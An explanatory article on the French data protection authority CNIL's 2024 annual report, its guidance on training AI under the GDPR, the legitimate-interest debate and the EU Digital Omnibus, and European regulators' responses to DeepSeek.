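# The CNIL's annual report for 2024: AI recommendations, DeepSeek and the EU AI Act

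## What does the CNIL's 2024 report say about AI?

The Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL) is France's independent data protection authority. Parliament set it up in January 1978 to protect the personal data that companies and public bodies hold, on paper as well as on computers. The CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025) describes four missions: informing people and protecting their rights; helping organisations comply with the law and advising the government on new legal texts; monitoring new technologies; and inspecting organisations and punishing breaches.

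Most of the law the CNIL enforces comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Every use of such data needs at least one of six legal bases: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, a person's vital interests, a task in the public interest, or legitimate interest. An organisation can rely on legitimate interest without asking for consent if the interest is lawful, the use is necessary and people's rights do not outweigh the interest. Whoever decides why and how to use the data is the "controller" and has most of the duties. A company that only follows a controller's instructions is a "processor".

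The CNIL has been able to issue fines since 2004, though it cannot fine the state. The maximum fine under the GDPR is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. A committee of CNIL members decides on sanctions, and the CNIL's president does not chair it. Since 2022, the committee's chair, or a member the chair picks, can also decide simple cases alone, with fines of up to €20,000.

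The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI and applies in stages from February 2025. It adds to the GDPR without replacing it, so a developer who trains a system on personal data may have to comply with both.

### The report and its figures

The CNIL published the report on 29 April 2025. French law requires one every year, and it describes the authority's work without setting new rules. The CNIL's guidance on AI is in separate documents, which the report describes.

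The CNIL's English announcement, *Annual report* (2025), leads with three figures for 2024: 331 corrective measures, 87 sanctions and €55,212,400 in fines. Some law-firm summaries misstate the number of corrective measures, which is the sum of the 87 sanctions, 180 formal notices (orders to comply by a deadline) and 64 reminders of legal obligations.

These totals are a poor guide to how strictly the CNIL treats AI. About nine-tenths of the money comes from a single €50 million fine against the telecoms company Orange, mainly for placing advertisements among users' emails without their consent. The 69 sanctions under the simplified procedure totalled only €715,500.

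The report describes the enforcement closest to AI in a separate chapter on inspections. In November 2024 the CNIL gave the interior ministry formal notice over software that analyses video automatically. The ministry had not sent it the required compliance undertakings and impact assessments, and inspectors had found one isolated use of facial recognition. The CNIL also gave formal notice to six municipalities that had installed software to analyse, in real time, the behaviour of people filmed in the street, which French law does not allow municipalities to do. It did not fine any of them.

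### The AI chapter

The chapter on AI (pages 37–42) is mostly about guidance and public awareness. The CNIL describes no investigation of an AI company in it and does not mention DeepSeek anywhere in the report.

The CNIL first explains the AI Act's four levels of risk, which run from minimal, with no specific obligations, to unacceptable. The unacceptable level includes social scoring and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, which the Act has prohibited since February 2025. The CNIL also reports that Europe's data protection authorities want to supervise the Act nationally, though this doesn't mean it has been decided that the CNIL will do so. In an accompanying interview, Claude Castelluccia, the computer scientist who handles AI on the CNIL's governing college, predicts that the GDPR will remain a pillar of AI regulation because so many systems depend on personal data.

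The most substantial part of the chapter covers the how-to sheets (*fiches pratiques*), the CNIL's guidance on applying the GDPR to AI development (p. 39).

The sheets are for people who build AI systems. On 18 July 2024, the CNIL published a first set of questions and answers for organisations that want to use generative AI. Its main advice is to start from a concrete need, then choose a system that fits it, considering the risks of the intended use and the system's limitations. The CNIL gives the example of a chatbot that helps employees with their writing, which carries less risk than a system that helps make decisions about customers, job applicants or citizens. Other answers cover whether to run a system on the organisation's own machines or in the cloud, how to train staff, and how to check that the use complies with the AI Act.

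Page 41 of the report describes a trick the CNIL played on passers-by. On 24 January 2024, its staff went to a public square in La Roche-sur-Yon, a town in western France, and invited people to try "Germain", supposedly a new AI voice assistant but actually a CNIL employee hiding nearby. People asked Germain for a phone number, help to stop smoking or a cycling route, and gave away personal details as they talked. One participant admitted to having given a first name out of politeness, as one would to a person. Afterwards, participants suggested that they had been so open because the questions seemed harmless or useful, the exchange felt like ordinary conversation, and they felt in control. The CNIL adds eight tips, such as keeping health information, bank details and passwords out of such conversations. The report doesn't say how many people took part or how much they disclosed, so its evidence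 is anecdotal.

Page 42 of the report describes a deepfake study that the CNIL's innovation laboratory, LINC, carried out with PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation. In late 2024 PEReN tested what quality of fake video a non-expert could produce, and whether it could fool an informed audience. According to the CNIL, the tools available online are easy to find and use, and people can barely detect the results. The report gives no sample sizes or detection rates. A LINC engineer quoted on the same page says, a little more cautiously, that such fakes can be hard to spot with the naked eye and that detection tools exist, though LINC was still assessing how well they work.

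Marie-Laure Denis, the CNIL's president, looks further ahead in the foreword. AI is the first priority in the authority's strategic plan for 2025–2028, ahead of the protection of minors and cybersecurity, and Denis sets out four lines of action on it:

- deepen the CNIL's own understanding of AI;
- keep clarifying the law, as part of European work, and keep supporting companies;
- make the public aware of what is at stake in AI and of how to exercise their rights;
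- design and put to use a method and tools for checking whether AI systems comply.

The last of these matters most for enforcement, because an authority that cannot test a model has to rely on what the developer says it contains.

### What the how-to sheets ask of developers

The sheets cover the development phase: designing a system, building its dataset and training the model. The CNIL has condensed them into an English summary, *AI system development* (2026), and a checklist, *Development of AI Systems* (2026).

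A developer starts by defining a purpose, which limits what data the project may use. For a general-purpose model, whose uses can't all be listed in advance, the CNIL accepts a description of the type of system, such as a large language model, and its technically feasible capabilities, but not "the development and improvement of an AI system". Researchers may start with a less precise purpose and refine it as the work goes on.

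Who is responsible depends on how much the customer decides. If the customer sets only a goal and the AI company designs the system, the company is the controller. If the customer also dictates the means and techniques, the company is a processor, and the two need a contract that records the customer's instructions.

The controller then picks a legal basis. Consent often suits data that people hand over directly, provided they can refuse without losing anything, and the developer should keep proof of consent. Asking for consent is usually impossible for data from the open web, and private companies mostly rely on legitimate interest, which the CNIL covers in a separate sheet.

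Developers who want to reuse data they collected for another purpose have to run a compatibility test. They consider whether the old and new purposes are linked, the context in which they collected the data, how sensitive the data are, what could happen to the people concerned and what safeguards are in place. The CNIL tells developers who use somebody else's dataset to check that it is not plainly illegal, for example the product of a leak. It does not expect them to audit everything the original publisher did. It recommends checking the dataset's source, any link to a crime or an official sanction, how well the collection is documented and any sensitive content, and considers these four checks generally sufficient.

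Data minimisation, the rule that an organisation uses only the personal data it needs, does not prohibit very large training sets. But developers should choose a less revealing format where it is sufficient, such as an age range instead of a full date of birth. They also should not use deep learning by default if a method that needs less personal data gives a similar result. The CNIL suggests testing such choices in a small trial run on synthetic or anonymised data.

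A data protection impact assessment is a structured analysis of a project's risks to people and of the measures to reduce them. The CNIL strongly recommends one when at least two of five criteria apply: sensitive data, large scale, vulnerable people, combined datasets, or new technology. It considers one necessary in principle for any system that uses personal data and falls into the AI Act's high-risk category. Developers must also set a retention period for each phase of the project. After development, they should keep any data needed for maintenance in separate storage with restricted access.

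Annotation means attaching labels to training data so that a model can learn from them. The CNIL advises annotators to label only what is objectively in the data. Where skin colour matters, for instance, they should record the colour of the pixels and not an ethnic origin.

The last step is security. The CNIL tells developers to log access to the data, review the logs regularly, and use verified file formats for their models. In the synthesis, it says the most likely weak points today are ordinary ones such as backups and interfaces, and it is less concerned about exotic attacks on the model itself.

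The CNIL's introductory sheet, *What is the scope of the AI how-to sheets?* (2024), says the recommendations "are not binding". Developers may depart from them on their own responsibility if they can justify their choices. But the sheets also restate duties from the GDPR itself, which developers must follow. For example, a company may label its images differently from the CNIL's advice if it can justify doing so, but it breaks the law if it has no legal basis for its training data.

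The CNIL took the same position when respondents to a public consultation complained that its security advice was too demanding for small organisations. In its *Synthèse des contributions* (June 2025), it replied that the measures are generally not mandatory and that developers should select them according to risk. It also declined to recommend homomorphic encryption as a general measure, because this way of computing on data without decrypting them is often impractical.

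### Twelve sheets, thirteen topics

The CNIL writes in the annual report that it published 12 sheets in 2024, nine of them in final form. It then lists 13 topics because it gives each half of sheet 4, on lawfulness, its own line. One half is about choosing a legal basis and the other about reusing data, according to the decision that adopted the first sheets, the CNIL's *Délibération n° 2024-011 du 18 janvier 2024* (2024). The CNIL's online index, *AI how-to sheets*, has a single sheet 4.

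The CNIL does not explain its figure of nine, but it probably includes two sheets finalised after 2024. Only sheets 1 to 7 were final by the end of that year, and the other five were consultation drafts. The CNIL finalised two of those drafts in February 2025, before the report came out, and the remaining three that summer.

| Sheet | Topic | Final version published |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which legal rules apply | April 2024 |
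| 2 | Purpose | April 2024 |
| 3 | Who is responsible | April 2024 |
| 4 | Lawfulness: legal basis; reuse of data | April 2024 |
| 5 | Impact assessment | April 2024 |
| 6 | Design choices | April 2024 |
| 7 | Data collection and management | April 2024 |
| 8 | Legitimate interest | June 2025 |
| 9 | Informing people | February 2025 |
| 10 | People's rights | February 2025 |
| 11 | Annotation | July 2025 |
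| 12 | Security | July 2025 |
| 13 | Whether the GDPR applies to a model | July 2025 |

The CNIL added sheet 13 to the 12 after the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted an opinion on AI models in December 2024. The law firm Hogan Lovells reported that sheet 8 came out on 19 June 2025 with a companion on web scraping, the automated collection of content from websites. The CNIL announced the end of the series on 22 July 2025, in *AI* (2025).

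### The February 2025 sheets: information and rights

The two sheets of 7 February 2025 cover developers' obligations to the people whose data they train on. In its announcement, *AI and GDPR* (2025), the CNIL presents them as proof that the GDPR is flexible enough for AI. The sheets are indeed quite flexible, partly in response to the consultation, which drew 62 contributions, including 43 from companies, professional bodies and law or consulting firms and three from civil society associations.

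As a rule, a developer must inform each person individually. If that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, a general notice, for example on a website, is enough. In its draft, the CNIL had asked for fairly precise information about sources, including the addresses of scraped pages. Many respondents objected, citing trade secrets, practical difficulty and the risk of helping attackers to extract data. The CNIL partly gave way, as it explains in the February *Synthèse des contributions* (2025). A developer with a few sources should still generally identify them precisely, but one with many can usually give categories and perhaps some main examples. Listing web addresses is now only good practice.

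Some respondents asked the CNIL to presume that individual notice is disproportionate for large language models. The CNIL refused, answering that the volume of data alone does not prove this. It does accept an exemption from individual notice for low-risk data collected lawfully from large numbers of websites, such as open encyclopedias, where people cannot be unaware that the data are public. This exemption covers a fair amount of ordinary language-model training.

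The sheet on rights is harder to apply because people can ask to see, correct or erase their data, or object to its use, in the trained model as well as in the dataset. A dataset can in principle be searched, but a model stores what it has learned as numerical parameters. The CNIL accepts that, with current techniques, a developer generally cannot find everything a model has memorised about one person.

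If a developer can demonstrate that it cannot identify someone in the dataset or the model, it may say so in its reply. It has no duty to collect or keep identifying data merely to answer such requests. The CNIL's rights sheet, *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, gives the example of photographs with blurred faces, where the developer need not keep the originals in case somebody asks. People can still supply information, such as a picture or a pseudonym, to help the developer find their data. If the developer can neither confirm nor rule out that the model has memorised their data, the CNIL recommends telling them so.

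When a request for correction or erasure succeeds, the default remedy is to retrain the model. Developers may batch requests and take up to three months. If retraining would be disproportionate, they can put filters around the model instead, provided they can show that the filters are effective and robust. The CNIL prefers general rules that detect and mask personal data to a blacklist of the people who complained. *CNIL’s Recommendations on AI and the GDPR*, a summary on AI-Regulation.com, notes that if the data come from a database connected to the model rather than from the model itself, the request should go to whoever added the database.

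This arrangement has a weakness, because retraining is the default only if the developer still has the training data. The CNIL says that a developer who cannot identify people need not keep the data for that purpose. A company that deletes its dataset after training, which is otherwise good practice, may therefore make retraining impossible. Filters would then be the realistic remedy, and the company has to show that they work. One respondent to the consultation stressed that developers must prove any claim that they cannot identify someone. The CNIL agrees, but the person making the request has little means of checking that proof.

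All of this assumes that the GDPR applies to the model. The CNIL's sheet 13, *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR*, covers that question. The GDPR applies if anyone could extract personal data from the model by means "reasonably likely to be used". Signs that a developer should try extraction attacks on its own model include rare or duplicated training data, a large number of parameters relative to the amount of data, and a model designed to generate content similar to its training data. Even if personal data can be extracted from the model, its use may fall outside the GDPR if the developer builds it into a system that blocks extraction and tests that system with attacks.

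Few companies have much practice at this. In July 2025 the CNIL said it was working with PEReN, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and a privacy research programme on a software library for such tests. The project, called PANAME, is a first step towards the auditing tools that Denis promised in the foreword.

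## When may developers train AI on personal data without consent?

In its annual report for 2024, the CNIL mentions legitimate interest only as the topic of one how-to sheet, which was still a draft. The CNIL opened a consultation on the draft on 10 June 2024 and finished the sheet in June 2025, so the annual report can't be relied on for what the sheet requires.

Private developers mostly rely on legitimate interest because consent is often hard to obtain at scale or when they collect data indirectly, according to the CNIL's *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026). The EDPB took a similar view in its July 2026 draft guidelines on web scraping, which effectively rule out consent as a legal basis, according to Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web*.

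In the consultation, some civil society groups argued that consent should be the rule and that data from users who agree would be enough to train models. The CNIL replied that the GDPR does not rank its legal bases. But a developer who cannot meet the conditions for legitimate interest needs consent, and other laws sometimes require it. The Digital Markets Act, for instance, limits how the largest online platforms may combine personal data from their different services.

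Public bodies have less room. They can use legitimate interest only for activities outside their official tasks, such as managing their staff.

### The three conditions

The interest has to be legitimate. The CNIL uses "interest" to mean the broader benefit that the developer or somebody else hopes to gain, as opposed to the specific purpose of using the data. It presumes that an interest is legitimate if it is clearly lawful, precise enough, and real rather than speculative. Its examples include scientific research, a chatbot that assists users, fraud detection and product improvements. An interest is not legitimate if the planned system is unrelated to the organisation's activities, or if nobody could legally deploy it.

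The EU's Court of Justice held on 4 October 2024 that a commercial interest can be a legitimate interest if it is not contrary to law. The case, C-621/22, concerned a Dutch tennis association that had passed its members' data to sponsors for payment. The Court pointed out that the association could have asked its members first, so the association still had to show that it needed to share the data without asking.

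Necessity means that using the data must serve the interest, and that no less intrusive method would do so. Using personal data is therefore not necessary if a model that uses none would serve the purpose. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) adds that necessity may depend on whether the developer has a direct relationship with the people concerned. A company can ask its own customers for permission far more easily than it can ask strangers. The CNIL also expects developers to take account of new techniques that need less personal data.

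The last condition, which decides most of the difficult cases, is the balance between the developer's interest and people's rights. The CNIL gives the interest more weight when it also benefits other people. For example, a private company that builds a system to detect online property fraud has a commercial interest, but its users and the public gain too. The same applies to speech recognition that helps people with disabilities fill in official forms. A vague interest such as "providing new services to its users" carries little weight.

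The developer has to weigh these benefits against the possible harm to people, both from training and from later use. Training may involve mass scraping or a leak of the dataset. Once in use, a model may repeat personal data from its training set (known as regurgitation) or make false claims about real people. The CNIL expects a developer to consider risks that come from the training itself, such as discrimination caused by unrepresentative data, but not to foresee every use of a model.

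People's reasonable expectations also count. These depend on whether people know the developer, whether they published the data themselves, what kind of site it was on, and which privacy settings they chose. The EDPB warns that mentioning AI training in a privacy policy does not by itself mean people could reasonably expect it.

### Safeguards and scraping rules

A developer whose interest seems too weak can add safeguards to shift the balance. These have to go beyond what the GDPR already requires, so a company gets no credit for basic security. The CNIL and the EDPB suggest, among other measures:

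- removing duplicates and rare entries from the data, which makes a model less likely to memorise them;
- replacing names and email addresses with invented ones;
- letting people opt out before training, without having to give a reason;
- waiting between collecting the data and using them, so that people have time to object;
- opening a help desk where people can report that a model has repeated their data.

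The CNIL does not regard web scraping as unlawful in itself. In its sheet on scraping, *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026), it asks for a case-by-case analysis and notes that it has called for a specific law on the practice. It also warns that copyright, database rights or a site's terms of use may prohibit scraping that the GDPR would allow.

Some of the scraping rules are mandatory. The table draws on the CNIL's replies to the consultation and on Hogan Lovells' *Development of an AI system*. A robots.txt file lists the parts of a site that automated visitors should not access, and a CAPTCHA is a test intended to block them.

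| | Mandatory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing data | Set precise criteria in advance; filter out unneeded categories, such as bank or location data | Collect only what anyone can read without an account and people know to be public |
| Choosing sites | Skip sites that object through robots.txt or a CAPTCHA; skip sites full of sensitive data or minors' data if filtering is impossible | Keep a default exclusion list, for example of health forums and genealogy databases; respect terms of use |
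| After collection | Delete irrelevant data as soon as they come to light | Anonymise or pseudonymise at once; avoid linking records about the same person |
| People's control | Provide the information and the right to object that the GDPR requires | Publicise the scraping widely; offer an opt-out before collection |

The two columns can overlap, because the CNIL says a developer may need some of the recommended measures to pass the balancing test, depending on the case.

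After the consultation, the CNIL required developers to respect robots.txt and CAPTCHAs, because sites use them widely and they clearly signal an objection to scraping. It continued only to recommend respecting terms of use, though these contractually bind a developer who has accepted them. One respondent had said that developers could not practically exclude every site that objects only in its terms.

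These signals give people only limited protection. *S’opposer à la collecte de données par des robots moissonneurs* (2026), from the CNIL's laboratory LINC, describes robots.txt and newer alternatives as unevenly adopted and limited in what they guarantee, and CAPTCHAs as far from infallible. The signals also express the wishes of the site's owner, which may differ from those of the people who post there.

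The CNIL had planned a voluntary register of organisations that scrape data for AI, which would have helped people find out whom to contact. Many of the companies it might have listed objected, and the CNIL suspended the project because it expected few to sign up.

### A chatbot trained on forum posts

One of the CNIL's examples shows how the conditions work together. A social network runs a public forum and wants to build a chatbot that searches users' posts and summarises the answers. The company trains it only on posts that users have deliberately made public, and leaves out private conversations and account information.

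The interest is lawful, specific and connected to the company's business. The company probably needs real posts, because the chatbot finds and summarises them, but it should still remove any personal details that training does not require. On the balance of interests, users benefit from better search and already know that anyone can read their posts. The company announces the project on its homepage, with a link that lets users opt out in advance. The CNIL considers that such a project will generally pass.

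Several changes of fact would alter the result:

- The company adds private messages. Users would not expect this, and the CNIL requires consent in a similar case, where an online coaching service wants to train a chatbot on clients' conversations.
- The company describes its aim only as "the provision of new services". The interest is then too vague to carry much weight.
- Tests show that posts stripped of personal data would train the chatbot equally well. Using the full posts is then unnecessary.
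- Another company scrapes the forum even though its robots.txt file prohibits this. The scraper breaks a mandatory rule, and the CNIL considers that such use cannot fall within people's reasonable expectations.
- The forum is for people with a particular illness. Their posts reveal health data, so the company also needs one of the GDPR's exceptions for sensitive data, such as the person having clearly made the information public.

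If the company had not told users about this purpose when it collected their posts, it would also have to run the compatibility test for reusing data. An outside developer could also succeed, and the CNIL gives the example of a text generator trained on public web sources, with measures against memorisation and a clear list of sources. An image generator would probably fail if its developer collected pictures indiscriminately, including from pornographic sites, took no precautions against memorisation and stated only a vague purpose.

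### Anonymous models and unlawful training

The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December 2024, after the Irish authority asked for a common position. The opinion applies the same three conditions for legitimate interest as the CNIL and leaves the result to be decided case by case. It goes further than the CNIL on what happens to a model after training.

A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data. One is that somebody extracts personal data directly from the model. The other is that the model reveals such data in its answers, whether or not the user was looking for it. Authorities consider the means people are reasonably likely to use, so a public model may have to withstand more kinds of attack than one that only a company's employees can access. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice from recordings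 can never be anonymous.

The developer has to prove anonymity with documents and test results. The CNIL could use the PANAME software to check those results. A test can prove that personal data can be extracted, but a failed attack does not prove that a better one would fail too.

If a developer had no valid legal basis for training, an authority can fine it or restrict its use of the data. It can also order the developer to erase part of the dataset or, if that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or even the model. The effect on later use depends on who runs the model and what remains in it:

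- If the same company runs a model that still contains personal data, the authority decides case by case how far the original breach affects later use.
- If another company runs such a model, the authority looks at whether that company made appropriate checks, for example on the source of the data and on any earlier finding by an authority or court.
- If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the original breach should not affect later use.

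The rule on anonymous models gives developers a good reason to invest in anonymisation. It also means that a company could train a model unlawfully and then run it lawfully. The authority could still punish the training, and the EDPB stresses that asserting anonymity is not enough.

### Objections to the CNIL's approach

Many respondents to the CNIL's consultation argued that before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, nobody could reasonably have expected AI training on their posts. They said people who publish something online may expect a search engine to index it, but not a company they have never heard of to train a model on it. Another respondent thought people have expected such training since ChatGPT's launch. The CNIL added criteria and examples rather than settle the question in general terms.

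The CNIL's answer is hard to apply to older posts. The GDPR's preamble refers to what people can expect "at the time and in the context of the collection" of their data. A developer could argue that collection happens when it scrapes a page, so a post written in 2015 and scraped in 2025 should be judged by what people expect in 2025. But the person who wrote the post had no chance to take AI training into account at the time, and an opt-out helps only if they hear about it soon enough to use it.

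Objecting after training is even harder. The GDPR lets people object when a company relies on legitimate interest, but they must give reasons connected to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. The CNIL therefore recommends an unconditional opt-out before training. Several respondents said this goes beyond what the law requires and that developers cannot easily identify people in scraped data. Some proposed a national or European opt-out list run by a public body, like Bloctel, the French register for people who do not want sales calls. The CNIL kept its recommendation and encouraged developers to create technical solutions, but it has not set up such a list.

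The EDPB now acknowledges in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), on which consultation closed on 30 October 2026, that developers cannot easily make a model unlearn something. Yet, as Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) points out, the EDPB does not always adjust its requirements to match. This makes the opt-out before training more valuable than any right people have afterwards.

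The CNIL's position is most vulnerable to legal challenge on sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation. The GDPR prohibits their use unless a specific exception applies, and a large scrape will almost certainly collect some. Some respondents suggested that data should count as sensitive only if a developer uses them to draw conclusions about individuals. The CNIL rejected this, citing a 2023 ruling against Meta in which the Court of Justice held that the company's intention is irrelevant.

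For sensitive data collected by accident, the CNIL relies on a different ruling, case C-136/17 from 2019, in which the Court held that a search engine's duties regarding such data apply within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities. The CNIL extends this to developers who do not target sensitive data, take every measure to keep them out and delete any they discover. Critics replied that the Court had considered search engines' role in informing the public, which AI developers do not necessarily share. One association argued that developers who cannot tell sensitive data from other data should not scrape on a large scale.

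The CNIL kept its position, and the EDPB's draft supports it. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, the draft does not treat accidental collection as automatically unlawful if the developer can demonstrate concrete safeguards before, during and after training. But the authorities' agreement does not bind the Court, which could still limit its 2019 ruling to search engines.

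### Court rulings and the Digital Omnibus

Early rulings in Germany went in Meta's favour. On 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer association's urgent request to stop the company from training AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The court accepted legitimate interest as the legal basis, partly because the posts were public and users could object. It decided in summary proceedings, without a full trial, and its ruling does not bind the CNIL or French courts. In August 2025, the higher regional court in Schleswig rejected a similar request from a Dutch foundation because it saw no urgency, so it did not decide whether the training was lawful.

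The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter in May 2025 and argued that the company should ask users for consent. The group has since turned its attention to the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's November 2025 proposals to amend EU digital laws.

The Commission proposed amending the GDPR to say that companies may rely on legitimate interest to train and operate AI under certain conditions. It also proposed a narrower definition of personal data. As the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* explains, data in which names and other direct identifiers have been replaced would no longer be personal data for a company that has no means of identifying the people behind them.

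The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, first opposed the AI clause and then accepted a version of it. In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a compromise text left out the clause. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that a further text of 21 May did the same. But the Irish presidency of the Council revived the idea, and on 21 October the member states agreed on a negotiating position, which the Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

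That position includes a new GDPR article on AI. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), it allows companies to use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that the Council did not accept the Commission's narrower definition of personal data.

Opinions differ on how much the AI article would change. KIberblick notes that companies already rely on legitimate interest for training and that the new article would remove legal doubt. Because the article refers to the GDPR's existing provision on legitimate interest, the three conditions would probably still apply in some form. noyb calls the change a "digital expropriation" and sees massive loopholes in it. Schrems told The Irish Times that everything people have ever entered into digital systems would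 become "fair game" for AI companies (*Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes*, 2026).

As of December 2026, none of these GDPR changes is law, although the part of the Omnibus that amends the AI Act has been in force since July. Parliament expects to adopt its position on the GDPR changes in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and will then negotiate the final text with the Council and the Commission.

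## What did the CNIL do about DeepSeek?

The CNIL does not name DeepSeek in its report on 2024, because the Chinese AI company's chatbot drew worldwide attention only in January 2025. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, had released its R1 model, which it said matched OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the cost. Within days, its app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US app store. DeepSeek disclosed in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026), Christakis and Raj's survey of how regulators responded.

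On 30 January 2025, a CNIL spokesperson said that its AI department "is currently analysing this tool". The CNIL would also question DeepSeek to better understand how the chatbot worked and its data protection risks, according to a Reuters story in the Cyprus Mail. The spokesperson did not announce a formal investigation, an order or a fine.

Some accounts blurred the difference between questioning DeepSeek and investigating it. CADE's *French privacy watchdog to investigate DeepSeek AI over data concerns* uses "investigate" in its headline but "question" in its text. Christakis and Raj list France among the countries where "investigations followed rapidly", but their entry on France contains only the January statement.

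A formal CNIL inspection can be a visit, a hearing, an online check or a written questionnaire. The CNIL carried out 323 inspections in 2025, only 27 of them by questionnaire, according to its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026). The spokesperson did not say whether the questions to DeepSeek would be part of an inspection. If the CNIL finds a breach, its president can give the company formal notice or refer the case to the sanctions committee. The CNIL can also sanction organisations for failing to answer its requests, as it did with 14 organisations in 2025 under its simplified procedure.

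### No published outcome in France

The CNIL's report on 2025, published in May 2026, does not name DeepSeek either, although it has a chapter on AI. Christakis and Raj, writing in January 2026, record nothing in France after the first statement.

This does not mean the CNIL has closed the file. Its sanctions committee decides case by case whether to publish a sanction, and sanctions under the simplified procedure are never public, as the CNIL's president, Marie-Laure Denis, told a parliamentary inquiry in April 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 27*, 2026). The CNIL also names very few of the organisations it inspects. DeepSeek may have answered the CNIL's questions, ignored them or never received them.

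The CNIL has only six staff in its AI department and received no new posts for 2026, even though its duties are growing.

### Does EU law apply to a company in Hangzhou?

The GDPR covers companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU. Having a website that is accessible from the EU is not enough, so a company can argue that it never meant to serve people there.

DeepSeek told the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante found that the website still worked in Italy and that people who had already registered could still use the service. It concluded that DeepSeek "unquestionably" offered its service to people in Italy.

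A company with a base in the EU normally deals with one lead data protection authority, in the country of its main establishment. That authority investigates and submits a draft decision to the others, and the EDPB settles any dispute between them. Many large platforms have their European headquarters in Dublin, so the Irish authority usually leads their cases. In 2025 it fined TikTok, which also has a Chinese parent company, about €530 million, partly for transferring data to China.

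DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU, so it had no lead authority there. Each national authority could act in its own country, which meant that DeepSeek faced many authorities at once and the CNIL did not have to wait for Ireland's data protection authority.

The GDPR also requires such a company to appoint a representative in the EU, whom authorities and users can contact. The representative is not an establishment, so appointing one does not give the company a lead authority.

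Collecting a fine from a company with no European base may be difficult. Denis told the inquiry that the state recovers about 98% of the value of the CNIL's fines, and that the exceptions include foreign operators the French authorities struggle to identify. When the CNIL fined the Chinese-founded retailer Shein €150 million over cookies in September 2025, it could address the decision to an Irish subsidiary.

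### Sending users' data to China

A company can send personal data from the EU to another country without extra safeguards if the European Commission has issued an "adequacy decision", which recognises that the country protects such data well enough. China has no such decision, so a company sending data there needs other safeguards, often standard contract clauses, and must check that local law does not undermine them. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner said that DeepSeek had not provided convincing evidence of protection equivalent to the EU's, and that Chinese authorities had extensive rights to access data.

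Christakis and Raj think Berlin may have applied the wrong rule. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a "transfer" happens when one organisation passes data to another outside the EU. A user in Lyon who types a question into DeepSeek's website gives the data directly to the company in China, so the rules on transfers do not apply to that step. DeepSeek would still need to have a legal basis, inform users clearly and keep the data adequately secure. The Garante relied on the security requirement when it objected to storage in China.

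This criticism is weaker if DeepSeek then passes the data to other companies. Berlin's commissioner referred to "Chinese data processors", and South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent the content of users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a ByteDance company. If DeepSeek did the same with European users' prompts, that could well be a transfer.

The problem is also different for people who run the R1 model on their own computers, since their prompts need not leave the machine. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, noted in *DeepSeek and data protection* (2025) that the model is available in the EU through platforms such as Hugging Face, but advised against installing it.

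### How other authorities responded

The Garante sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January 2025. It asked what personal data the company collected and why, on what legal basis, whether it stored the data in China and what it had used to train its system. It also asked how the company informed people about any web scraping. It gave DeepSeek 20 days to reply, according to Fortune's *Italy briefly blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns* (2025).

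DeepSeek replied the next day, and on 30 January the Garante banned it from processing Italian users' data and opened a formal investigation. Lewis Silkin's *DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the Garante called the reply "completely insufficient". The Garante also objected that the privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of data.

The table shows how this compares with other authorities' actions, mostly from Christakis and Raj. The last column gives the position in January 2026.

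| Authority | Action in 2025 | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Questions on 28 January, block on 30 January | Block still in force |
| Ireland | Questions on 29 January | None published |
| France | Announced questions on 30 January | None published |
| Netherlands | Warned users and announced an investigation into data sent to China on 3 February | None recorded |
| Greece | Opened an investigation on 6 February | DeepSeek appointed an EU representative in May |
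| Berlin | Asked DeepSeek to comply or withdraw its apps on 6 May; contacted Apple and Google on 27 June | Apps still available |
| South Korea | Questions on 31 January; DeepSeek withdrew its app on 15 February | App back on 28 April, after changes |

In Belgium, the consumer organisation Testachats filed a complaint on 29 January. Lewis Silkin reports that the Belgian authority opened an investigation the next day, but other coverage reports only that the authority confirmed receiving the complaint.

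Several authorities also warned the public directly. Luxembourg's authority told people never to enter personal or confidential data into the online chatbot. The Dutch authority pointed out that users who upload other people's data may be sending that data to China without those people's knowledge. Lithuania's SDPI (2025) advised people to avoid the app or think carefully before entering sensitive data. Christakis and Raj record no such warning from the CNIL. The CNIL did publish a general guide to stopping chatbot companies from training on users' conversations. UNIL's *Artificial Intelligence and privacy* notes that the CNIL takes no position in the guide on whether those companies comply with the GDPR.

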